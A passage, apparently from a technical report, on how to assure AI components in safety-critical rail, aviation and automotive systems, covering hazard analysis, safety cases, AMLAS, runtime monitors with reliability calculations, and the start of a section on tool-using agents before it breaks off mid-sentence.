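TR 5469 contains only information and advice for developers, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that engineers use to develop or verify safety functions. Developers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards, so integrity levels would remain in place. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical products, lists an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

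The specification was still a draft in mid-2026. The comment period for its third part, which gives examples of application, closed in April, according to Serbia's standards institute. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026), which has an engineer on the working group as a voting member, warned before a 30 June webinar that the content could still change.

The drafters have also had to consider systems below SIL 1, where functional safety standards require little. Kindermann reports that some people would regulate these systems lightly, but is uneasy about developers who put data into a system and are satisfied when it behaves well. Kindermann thinks they should at least manage their requirements, track versions and provide solid proof that the concept works. In October 2025, Kindermann described this as the direction of the group's work. The same demands would be reasonable for any developer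 new to safety engineering. If they applied only to AI, an advisory detector with a neural network would need a documented safety process, while a hand-written detector with the same job and the same low level would not.

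## Can requirements start from hazards and a safety argument instead?

An integrity level limits how often an obstacle detector may miss something, but it does not specify what the detector must do on a bend, in low sun or when someone steps out from behind a signal post. Engineers can get requirements that specific by starting from an accident and working back to what each part of the train must do to prevent it. They can then argue, with evidence, that the finished train does those things. They can start this work without knowing whether the detector is a neural network.

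### From an accident to a requirement

One way to work backwards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as failures of control. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas describe four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

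For the driverless freight train, the loss is the death or injury of someone on the track. The hazard is that the train is heading for an obstacle without enough room to stop. A braking controller decides when to brake, using the detector's reports, and it can act unsafely in four ways:

- it does not brake when there is an obstacle ahead
- it brakes when it should not, for example stopping the train in a burning tunnel
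- it brakes too late
- it releases the brakes too soon, for example because a person has moved behind a post

Analysts turn each unsafe action into a constraint by stating what must happen instead. Suppose a train travels at 80 km/h, decelerates at 0.5 m/s², and starts to brake two seconds after an obstacle comes into view. It needs about 540 metres to stop, so the detector must report obstacles at least that far away. On a bend where trees hide everything beyond 300 metres, no detector can do this, so the constraint applies to the train's speed instead, which must stay below 59 km/h. An engineer who only rated the function "detect obstacles" might have missed that speed limit.

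In the last step, analysts look for causes. The detector might miss the person, or its report might arrive late because the computer is busy. The controller might also mishandle a correct report, as the Uber test car's software did when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

Rating a function assigns one level to everything the detector does, while a hazard-based analysis produces a separate requirement for each way the detector could contribute to harm. STPA does not limit how often a train may break a constraint, so engineers still need an integrity level or a numerical target. The developer has to demonstrate that the constraints are met, and the level determines how strict the assessment is.

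A detector can violate a constraint even when every part is working, as when low sun hides a person from the camera. Engineers who listed only the parts that could fail would miss this case. Under ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards like this, developers redesign the product or restrict its use to address known dangerous scenarios. They also search for unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

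### What a safety case contains

Developers can present the resulting argument as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The paper traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

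Developers often draw the argument as a diagram. They put the main claim at the top and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also write down the context and assumptions. The main claim for the freight train might be that the detector is acceptably safe on one line at up to 80 km/h, assuming that fences keep cattle off the track. If the railway took down the fences, the argument would no longer hold, even though the software had not changed.

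Two standards for road vehicles use a safety argument. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, calls for a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists topics the case must address, whatever techniques the developer uses. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument about the AI system inside a vehicle, so whether it applies depends on the technique used.

### AMLAS, a safety case for a learned component

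*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method. At each stage the developer produces evidence and fills in a template for one part of the safety case. The paper's example is a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

The first stage, scoping, starts from the hazard that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction, and no part of this stage depends on machine learning. Analysts decide how many misses are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They also consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each one, and how much distance the car needs to brake. They conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also report a sign that isn't there in fewer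 than 1% of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

In the second stage, developers translate these requirements into terms that suit a trained model. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and when signs are partly hidden or damaged. These conditions give up to 1,728 combinations.

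The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant, accurate, complete and balanced between types of sign. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not appear on British roads. It also finds too few pictures of heavy rain and adds artificial ones. The team divides the data into three sets and keeps one hidden from the developers for the final tests.

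Developers train the model in the fourth stage and record the reason for each decision. Several versions may meet the requirements, so they have to choose between one that misses fewer signs and one that raises fewer false alarms. In the fifth stage, independent testers use the hidden pictures, which deliberately include difficult ones, such as a half-covered sign in fog and poor light. They may also use mathematical methods to find how thick the fog can get before the model's score falls below 0.90.

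The sixth stage covers moving the model to the car's own computer, which may need a compressed version. Testers repeat their checks there, and the developer plans how to monitor the model in service. Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody foresaw. For example, when a hospital used a prostate cancer diagnosis system, people discovered that it could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

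The translation in the second stage is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the detector misses one stop sign in 20 in every frame and finds the other 19 in every frame. Averaged over all the signs, it meets the 95% requirement, but the car drives through one stop sign in 20. A mean average precision of 0.90 could hide the same problem. AMLAS requires developers to justify the translation, but Hawkins, who helped develop AMLAS, acknowledges with Shahbeigi in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025) that it gives no detailed guidance on how to write such requirements.

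They add that some concepts, such as "pedestrian", cannot be fully specified, so people labelling pictures must use their own judgement. In one experiment they cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave the same label only 81% of the time. A team could check its data thoroughly and still train the model on an inconsistent definition of what it should detect.

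If programmers had written the stop-sign detector by hand, the scoping stage would be the same, and the hidden pictures and the tests on the car's computer would still be useful. But the programmers would not need a training log or rules about balanced training data. AMLAS therefore starts with requirements that apply to any technique and becomes specific to machine learning in its second stage. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues say that covering reinforcement learning will need further work.

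### Three properties for any technique

The Overarching Properties are more general. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* explains that the FAA brought experts together to reduce the existing objectives for software and hardware to a small set less tied to particular techniques. In 2016 the group presented three properties, all of which a product needs.

- Intent means that the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what its stakeholders need. Those needs include any that come from the safety assessment or from regulations.
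- Correctness means that the product does what the description says in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable impact, which is an impact that would undermine the safety assessment.

These properties match the three checks that Bloomfield and Rushby find in conventional assurance, and Daw and Holloway agree that the ideas are not new. The Overarching Properties change who decides what the developer has to show. DO-178C contains the objectives, and the applicant discusses with the authority how to meet them. Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant also has to propose the objectives and argue that they are sufficient. The group tried to write general criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so it published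 the properties without the criteria.

Strictness still depends on the consequences of failure. Engineers assess the aircraft's safety and assign a DAL before they use the properties, and a higher level calls for more thorough evidence.

### Applying the properties to neural networks

The FAA sponsored engineers at General Electric to try this approach on neural networks. For the first phase, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) examines a battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply, which was only DAL D. The argument is based on eleven premises, each of which the developer must support with evidence.

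| Property | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover every relevant need and can be verified; the training data contain no incorrect or malicious examples; the component can deal with abnormal inputs |
| Correctness | The developer trained the network on the intended data; separate test data represent the operating conditions; the component meets its requirements and handles abnormal inputs |
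| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every dangerous failure mode; the requirements mitigate each one |

Paul and colleagues dropped two premises about the training data for the battery monitor. They treat training data as roughly equivalent to the most detailed requirements in conventional software, which developers do not normally have to review at DAL D. The integrity level therefore affects how much evidence the argument needs.

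*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, an invented system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit, where a filter rejects abnormal pictures and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three estimates and tells the autopilot how to steer.

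The engineers derived requirements for the network from hazards. Misleading estimates from the camera units could cause incorrect steering, which could be catastrophic. An estimate can be misleading if the picture is slightly tilted or noisy in a way that the training data did not cover. The engineers therefore required the training data to include all known natural variations that could affect the network's output. This requirement comes from a specific hazard but makes sense only for a learned component.

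Innocuity needed a different kind of argument, because nobody can identify the parts of a neural network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues argue that no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact if the safety assessment lists every failure condition and the developer has dealt with each one. This holds only if the list is complete, which they acknowledge is hard to prove for such systems in the real world.

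The network may also give a wrong answer for an ordinary picture because its training data included nothing similar. Paul and colleagues count this as a failure condition if it could endanger the aircraft, although developers expect such mistakes from a trained model and do not usually call them failures. ISO 21448 similarly covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. A camera unit can't detect this kind of mistake, so the 2026 argument also allows it to be handled by components that use the network's output. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check will not detect a mistake that two networks share, because their estimates will agree.

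The study shows how to structure an argument, but not that a real network could pass at DAL A. The network was trained on 179,327 simulator pictures, all showing one type of aircraft on one runway from a camera on the right wing. In tests, its average squared error was four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. These data could not support claims about other runways or the cameras on the nose and left wing.

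Paul and colleagues also list questions that someone still has to answer:

- how the filter should recognise abnormal pictures
- how to estimate a network's probability of failure
- how to test whether the data represent the operating conditions
- how to detect a network's failures while it is running
- whether the argument should include some explanation of the network's design

Most of these questions would not arise in the same form for hand-written software. The study also uses the properties mainly for the neural networks, and developers can apply DO-178C and other existing standards to everything else. The technique therefore affects which components go through the new process, even though the properties apply to any technique.

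### Arguments that only confirm a conclusion

People who write safety cases usually want the product to pass, so they may look only for evidence that it is safe. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk. But the people who prepared the case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified.

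Feakins and colleagues call such a document "paper safety". They reply that a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the product leaves service, so that engineers can act on what they learn. They give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with tests such as bird strikes providing only part of the evidence. They criticise many proposed safety cases for advanced AI models for concentrating on tests shortly before release.

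Starting the safety argument early would have helped with the Nimrod, whose safety case came decades after its design, but developers who start early still have an interest in a favourable result. Independent testers with hidden data give some protection, and AMLAS includes both. Developers can also record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025) includes defeaters for three aviation systems. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to change how people approached them, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

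### Assessors who lack skill or disagree

Noticing that a developer left a claim out of a safety case takes more expertise and time than seeing that an item is missing from a checklist. The French rail authority EPSF admitted in 2023 that it had no expertise in machine learning. Templates such as those in AMLAS can help, although Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in an unsuitable setting can be dangerous.

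Assessors may also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One might accept a stop-sign detector that finds signs in 95% of frames on average, while another might require 95% for each sign. Varchev and colleagues argue that authorities can reduce this problem by comparing arguments from different companies with similar technology and identifying best practices. Daw and Holloway think checklists work well once people agree on the objectives and how to meet them, so arguments may be most useful while a technique is new.

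Feakins and colleagues are more doubtful about turning arguments into fixed standards, because they value being able to adapt a safety case to each system and its context. But a company needs to know what evidence an authority will accept before it spends years on a product. Where assessors have approved the same kind of evidence many times, a standard could list it as acceptable and still let companies argue for using other evidence.

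### How much confidence an argument can give

Leveson argued in 2011 that most writing about safety cases was opinion or advice on preparing them, with little data on whether they worked. More recent publications have not settled whether they do. Daw and Holloway list 14 applications of the Overarching Properties, including an autopilot, a code generator and several neural networks. These show that engineers can construct the arguments, but not whether the resulting products have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how effective AMLAS is. Conventional standards have a similar weakness, since Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence for the practices those standards recommend. Aviation, however, at least has a record of decades of safe flight.

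Even a good argument leaves some doubt. If an assessor were 95% sure of each of the nine premises that applied to the battery monitor, and the doubts were independent, the assessor would be only 63% sure that all nine were true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that developers often state their main claim as a simple yes or no when the evidence does not support one. A developer could instead say how confident it is and which premises are least certain. For example, the engineers in the later work on the battery monitor could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data might not represent real operation. Daw and Holloway value this result because the argument exposed the gap.

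In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine where the uncertainty in such arguments comes from. They propose extending conventional methods to bring AI-based systems closer to the integrity of other safety-critical systems, but expect this to close only part of the gap. For a driverless train, the railway could deal with the remaining uncertainty by lowering the speed limit, keeping a driver on board or not using the detector at all. If the railway accepts the uncertainty without such a measure, its safety case has the same flaw as the Nimrod's.

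### Where technique returns

The three obstacle detectors from earlier sections can share the same main claim and constraint, but their developers must prove different things.

| Part of the argument | Hand-written detector | Symbolic detector | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Report obstacles at least 540 metres away | The same | The same |
| One way to break it | A size threshold that excludes a child | A rule that treats a fallen signal post as part of the railway | A picture unlike the training data |
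| Evidence about the design | Tracing from requirements to code | Review of the facts and of how the rules combine | Checks on the data and the training |
| Evidence about behaviour | Tests with varied obstacles | The same | The same, with pictures the developers have not seen |

Technique therefore plays no part in deciding what the detector must do, but it matters when analysts ask how the detector could fail, before they reach the evidence at the base of the safety argument. The General Electric engineers could name incorrect steering as a hazard without thinking about neural networks, but they had to understand networks to see that a tilted picture might cause it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) similarly proposes one approach for both narrow and general-purpose AI, but pays particular attention to dangerous behaviour that may emerge from the most advanced models.

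Systems that use machine learning can need different kinds of evidence. Varchev and colleagues applied the Overarching Properties to a runway guidance system, a collision avoidance network and an engine monitor, and found that the right strategy depended on the technology and its use. The argument for the runway system relied on the quality of its pictures. The collision avoidance network copied a table that engineers had already validated, so its argument could rely more on mathematical proof.

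A safety argument handles hybrid systems better than a rule that depends on how the system is labelled. A developer who relabelled the distilled decision tree as conventional software would still have to explain why its threshold of 31.7 centimetres is narrow enough to protect a child. That explanation would lead the assessor back to the network and its training data.

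## Can an independent monitor make the technique matter less?

A developer who cannot show that a car's neural network is always right may still be able to show that its mistakes will not reach the brakes. Engineers do this with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks another component's output during operation and blocks or replaces anything unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to guard learned components with simpler ones relies on such monitors. If the monitor is good enough, an assessor needs less evidence about the network.

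### How the arrangement works

With an independent monitor, one component proposes an action, a simpler and thoroughly assured monitor checks it, and a safe fallback takes over if the check fails. Suppose a learned program chooses a freight train's speed to save energy, and proposes 95 km/h where the limit is 80. The monitor compares the proposal with the stored limit, rejects it and applies the brakes. Because the monitor doesn't have to work out how to save energy, it can be a short program that engineers trace and test in the usual way.

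The monitor must also act early enough. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) attributes to work by Sha in 2001, a decision module hands control to a verified fallback whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe range. A monitor that acted only after the train had entered a 40 km/h curve at 80 km/h would be too late.

The rail version is the safety bag, an independent computer that EN 50716 recommends. It has its own specification and checks whether the main computer's actions are safe, not whether they are correct. If a signalling computer holds a train at a red light for no reason, it has made a mistake, but the safety bag does not need to intervene.

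In aviation, the standards body ASTM International calls this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers it as an alternative to assuring a complex or unassured function during design, and also covers off-the-shelf functions not developed to aerospace standards. A function can qualify if the usual evidence is missing for any reason, so the practice can apply to a learned component or to a hand-written program whose supplier kept no development records. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied the 2017 edition to a learned component. ASTM requires the safety assessment to set the DAL for the monitor and the other protective parts.

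A monitor can also lower the assurance level the main component needs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that aircraft guidelines at the time suggested a Level A system could consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. That combination would be useful for machine learning, because the first issue of ED-324 goes no higher than DAL C.

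### An expert system as the monitor

The monitor can itself use AI techniques. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) describe a safety module for ELEKTRA, an electronic railway interlocking that ITT was developing in Austria. They were building a prototype in OPS83, an AI language, with 100 to 200 safety assertions written as if-then rules. A rule might, for example, forbid the interlocking to move a set of points while a train has a route over them.

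In the late 1980s, most AI languages were too slow for real-time process control. Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988), in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, present a faster one, PAMELA, in which an urgent rule can interrupt one that is already running. Their company, by then Alcatel Austria, was using it to build an expert system that would monitor railway stations with hundreds of rules.

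ELEKTRA went into service in 1989. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that the system used two channels with different designs and that about 15 installations were running. Thales, a later supplier, rates it at SIL 4 and lists installations in Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Switzerland. The one at Linz central station controls 232 switches and 507 signals.

Together these sources make it likely that a symbolic AI system has done safety-critical work on railways, but they do not prove it. The 1987 paper describes a prototype, and the 1988 paper does not name ELEKTRA, although Theuretzbacher worked on both. Thales does not say whether the current product still uses if-then rules.

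ELEKTRA began service before the first edition of the European rail software standard appeared in 2001, so it did not go against the standard's advice at the time. Installations continued after that. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reported one with 188 points at Wels. But the 2011 edition's entry on AI fault correction would not clearly have applied to the ELEKTRA module, which only checked for unsafe actions. Under the broader 2023 entry, a company proposing the same module today would have to justify using AI, even though the module is meant to make another program safer.

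A set of rules may also be easier to assure in a monitor than in the component it monitors. A large set is hard to review when its rules can combine to produce new commands. But if a monitor's rules can only forbid commands, adding a rule can never permit something that another rule forbids. Reviewers can then check each rule by itself and concentrate on whether any are missing.

### Checking a learned track detector

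The French company CLEARSY has tried the approach on a neural network that looks for clear track. It did the study for the International Union of Railways, whose freight and safety director presented it in July 2025. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes four steps:

1. A neural network examines a picture from one camera and draws two lines where it thinks the rails are.
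2. The monitor searches for edges along those lines in a picture from a second camera.
3. It checks that the lines are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, the standard distance between rails, and that they turn and climb no more sharply than a railway can.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the verified path and reports that distance as clear. If it cannot verify a path, it reports zero.

The second camera protects against a fault in the first, because the lines will match both pictures only if both cameras work and point the right way.

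CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety relies solely on the monitor. The reported distance must always be shorter than the length of track that is actually clear, so that the train can stop before the first obstacle. The developer has to show that a verified path really is clear, that the formula for the distance is right, that the code implements it correctly, and that the computer runs the code correctly. None of these claims is about the network, which CLEARSY trained on only 650 pictures from a train simulation game. The network reached about 90% accuracy, which would be far too low if safety depended on it.

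This division of labour works because finding rails in a picture is much harder than checking a suggested pair of lines. Henon concludes that the method suits problems whose solutions are easier to verify than to find. He presents the work as a proof of concept.

The least convincing step in the safety argument is that a verified path must be clear. Henon reasons that only clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart, but a child standing midway between the rails could leave both visible. If the camera is three metres above straight, level track, and the child is 1.2 metres tall and 40 centimetres wide, the rails behind the child look closer together, but even level with the top of the child's head they look as far apart as 86 centimetres would at the child's distance. The child hides neither rail, so every check that Henon lists could pass. A person standing just outside the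 rails could also go unnoticed and be hit, because a train is wider than its track.

Distance is another difficulty, as Henon acknowledges for cameras without zoom. Suppose the rails are 5.3 pixels apart in the picture at 540 metres, the stopping distance calculated earlier for a train at 80 km/h. If the monitor places one rail a pixel too close to the other, it measures a gap of 4.3 pixels and calculates a distance of about 665 metres. It could then overstate the length of track it had verified by 125 metres. A real product would need better cameras, other sensors or a large safety margin.

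### How much safer a monitor makes the system

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to calculate the benefit of pairing a complex component with a very simple one. Their research grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two reactor shutdown systems. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

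If two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, both will fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as an overheating reactor or an obstacle on the track. Experiments suggest that failures are often not independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together too often for the failures to be independent. Some cases are hard for everyone, so a case on which one program fails is more likely than average to make another fail.

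Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simpler component. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let p_A be the probability that the main component fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The system can fail only if the main component fails and the monitor is imperfect. Since imperfection is a permanent property of the monitor, a failure of the main component on one difficult demand does not make it any more likely. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

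P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If both are 10⁻³, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The values of p_A and p_B are known.
- An imperfect monitor fails every time the main component does. This is deliberately pessimistic.
- A perfect monitor always brings the system to a safe state when the main component fails.
- The safety requirement that defines a failure is itself correct.

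In practice assessors have to estimate both values, and the same misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both components. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, a limit that British nuclear assessors use. The total is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the simple product. Improving either component further would hardly reduce this total.

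The table applies these figures to the freight train, assuming an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours. The proposed limit for the detector is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

| What the assessor gives credit for | Failures per obstacle | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Network only, p_A = 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Network and monitor, no common cause | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Network and monitor, C = 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
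| Monitor only, C = 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁷ |

The last row corresponds to CLEARSY's approach. A developer who claims nothing for the network does not have to produce evidence about it, but the whole safety claim then depends on the monitor. If the developer can also show by testing that the network misses no more than one obstacle in 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of about 90.

Littlewood and Rushby had a conventional main component in mind, but no step in the calculation depends on how engineers built it. They consider testing a feasible way to support a claim that the failure probability is as low as about 10⁻⁴, provided each kind of test case appears as often as it would in real operation. For a network, that condition may be the hardest to meet. If a test consisted mostly of stalled cars, for example, engineers would learn little from it about how often the network misses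 people.

Assessors judge the monitor's figure from testing, proof and review of a simple program. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. They also describe how assessors can account for their doubts: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

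### What the monitor checks

Even a monitor with no faults is useful only if it checks the right thing. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and its alarm had reset part of the electronics. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of an electronic fault.

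Littlewood and Rushby also examine an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but a faulty computer could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate monitor measured the fuel level, but the cockpit warning system ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. That would have given an earlier warning and seems unlikely to cause many false ones. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the system's safety case, because detailed software requirements may contain the mistake the monitor is supposed to catch.

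Bishop's review supports this advice. In one experiment on reactor software, only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. If engineers write the main program and its monitor from the same incomplete specification, both may fail to handle the same situation.

A simple monitor can check few properties of perception. It can detect when a speed exceeds a limit or two train routes cross, because engineers can define these conditions exactly. Obstacles have no such definition, so a monitor for an obstacle detector would itself have to recognise them. CLEARSY instead checks for rails, which have a known shape, but detecting both rails does not guarantee that nothing is between them.

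The monitor also needs reliable inputs. If it uses the same camera as the network, dirt on the lens may hide a person from both. Separate cameras help against dirt, but not against fog. In CLEARSY's design, fog is fairly harmless because the monitor reports zero when it cannot detect the rails. Fog would be dangerous in a design that reported clear track whenever the monitor detected no obstacle.

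*GURU* cites research showing that a network's confidence estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data. An independent check is most useful in those conditions, so stopping the train when the network's own confidence is low may not be an adequate substitute.

### False alarms and fallbacks

A monitor adds a new way for the system to fail, because it can reject a safe action. Suppose a train's monitor checks ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly rejects one in a million. The train will stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. To stop needlessly only once in a year of continuous running, the train would need a monitor that wrongly rejects no more than about one picture in 315 million.

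Engineers could require ten rejections in a row before the train brakes. This would keep most isolated errors from stopping the train, but it would add a second's delay, in which a train at 80 km/h travels 22 metres. It would not help if a shadow caused errors for several seconds. Frequent false stops also put pressure on the railway to loosen the check or switch it off.

A false stop mostly just delays a freight train. Littlewood and Rushby argue that where a false alarm is itself dangerous, as on Flight 903, there must be much stronger evidence that the monitor will not raise one. As an example, they say the probability of this kind of imperfection might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, though test results could allow a higher figure. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for Flight 903.

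The simplest designs also rely on a safe state, such as a stationary train or a reactor that has shut down. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so when one component fails, another has to take over. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues) describes how the Airbus A320 handles this. Each flight control computer runs two differently designed programs on the same inputs. If their results differ, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The computers that control pitch run four different programs between them, and the pilots have a limited mechanical backup.

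Using different versions of the software is expensive. Powell and colleagues cite a real system in which it added between 42% and 71% to the cost of the work from functional specification to system testing. The approach is also hard to copy for a learned component, because the fallback has to do at least a basic version of the same job. If a network uses cameras to guide a pilotless aircraft to a runway, the fallback also has to find somewhere to land. Engineers could give it a satellite navigation signal and a stored list of runways. But if it needed cameras too, they might have to use a second network, and they would then have to work out how to assure that one.

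### Functions that suit a monitor

A monitor is most useful when engineers can define a safe output exactly, check it with trustworthy data and switch to a fallback in time. The table applies these conditions to five functions.

| Function of the main component | What a monitor could check | Fallback | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes through a station | No two routes conflict | Signals stay red | Good |
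| Choosing a train's speed | The train can keep to every limit ahead | Brakes | Good |
| Steering an aircraft in flight | Speed and angles stay within safe limits | Simpler assured controller | Good if the fallback can keep control |
| Finding the track ahead | Both rails are visible and correctly spaced | Stop | Partial, since it can miss a person between the rails |
| Recognising obstacles | No simple property | Stop | Poor |

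For the first two functions, the technique need not affect the safety evidence much. The railway could use a neural network, an expert system or hand-written code to choose the train's speed, and the assessor would mostly examine the monitor and the brakes. The operator would still want to know how often the component chooses an unsafe speed, since each rejection delays the train.

For obstacle detection, a monitor can deal with only part of the hazard. It could stop the train from exceeding the speed limit or running beyond the visible rails, but it would still depend on the network to detect the child between the rails. The developer would therefore need evidence about the network's training data and detection performance, at the integrity level required for preventing a collision with a child.

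## What should be assured when an AI agent chooses its own tools and tasks?

A monitor for a train's speed works because the component it checks does one job and produces one kind of output. An AI agent, by contrast, takes a goal, chooses steps that might reach it and carries them out, often by calling other software as tools. People already use agents to write programs, look things up and make bookings, and a railway could connect one to its maintenance system. Rules based on technique depend on an assessor knowing what a product consists of, and integrity levels depend on engineers knowing what it does. An agent's components and its function can both change after release.

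### How a tool-using agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a harness. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), an agent's operator specifies its model, a written role, a set of tools and a first task. The harness then runs a loop.

1. It sends the model the role, the list of tools and the task.
2. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call, such as a database query.
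3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next.
4. The model replies again, and the loop ends when it has no more calls to make.

The model only ever produces text. The harness turns this text into actions, so it is also a place where engineers can refuse one.

Suppose a railway builds an agent to schedule track maintenance. The agent can query the databases of defects, crews and trains, write and run code, and issue work orders. A planner asks it to reduce the delays that next week's track work will cause. The agent looks up the planned jobs, writes a short program to search for a schedule with less delay, runs it and sends new orders to the crews.

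This agent is a hybrid system. The model is a learned component, the databases and the harness are conventional software, and the scheduling program uses optimisation. But the scheduling program did not exist until the planner made the request, and nobody reviewed it before it ran.

Suppose that a blank due date in the defect database means "inspect immediately", but the agent's program treats it as "no deadline" and postpones the inspection of a cracked rail by a month. The database returned the right record, the program ran without an error, and the order system delivered the order it received. The mistake is in the assumption the agent made when it connected the three at runtime.

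### Three kinds of rule for one agent

A technique-based rule would start with the language model. CENELEC's rail table would advise against using it for any run-time function with a SIL, and the first issue of aviation's ED-324 would exclude it. Neither document fits the scheduling program well. CENELEC's draft advice on AI development tools suits code that engineers can check before it enters service. The maintenance agent runs its code seconds after writing it, so the development tool has become part of the product. The railway could still assure the permanent parts by technique, for example by tracing the order system's code to its requirements. That evidence would be useful, but it would not reveal the misread blank.

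A function-based rule needs a function to rate. If the planner asks how many crews are free on Tuesday, a wrong answer wastes some time. If the planner asks for fewer delays, the agent may postpone the inspection of a cracked rail, and a train could derail. The railway could deal with this in several ways:

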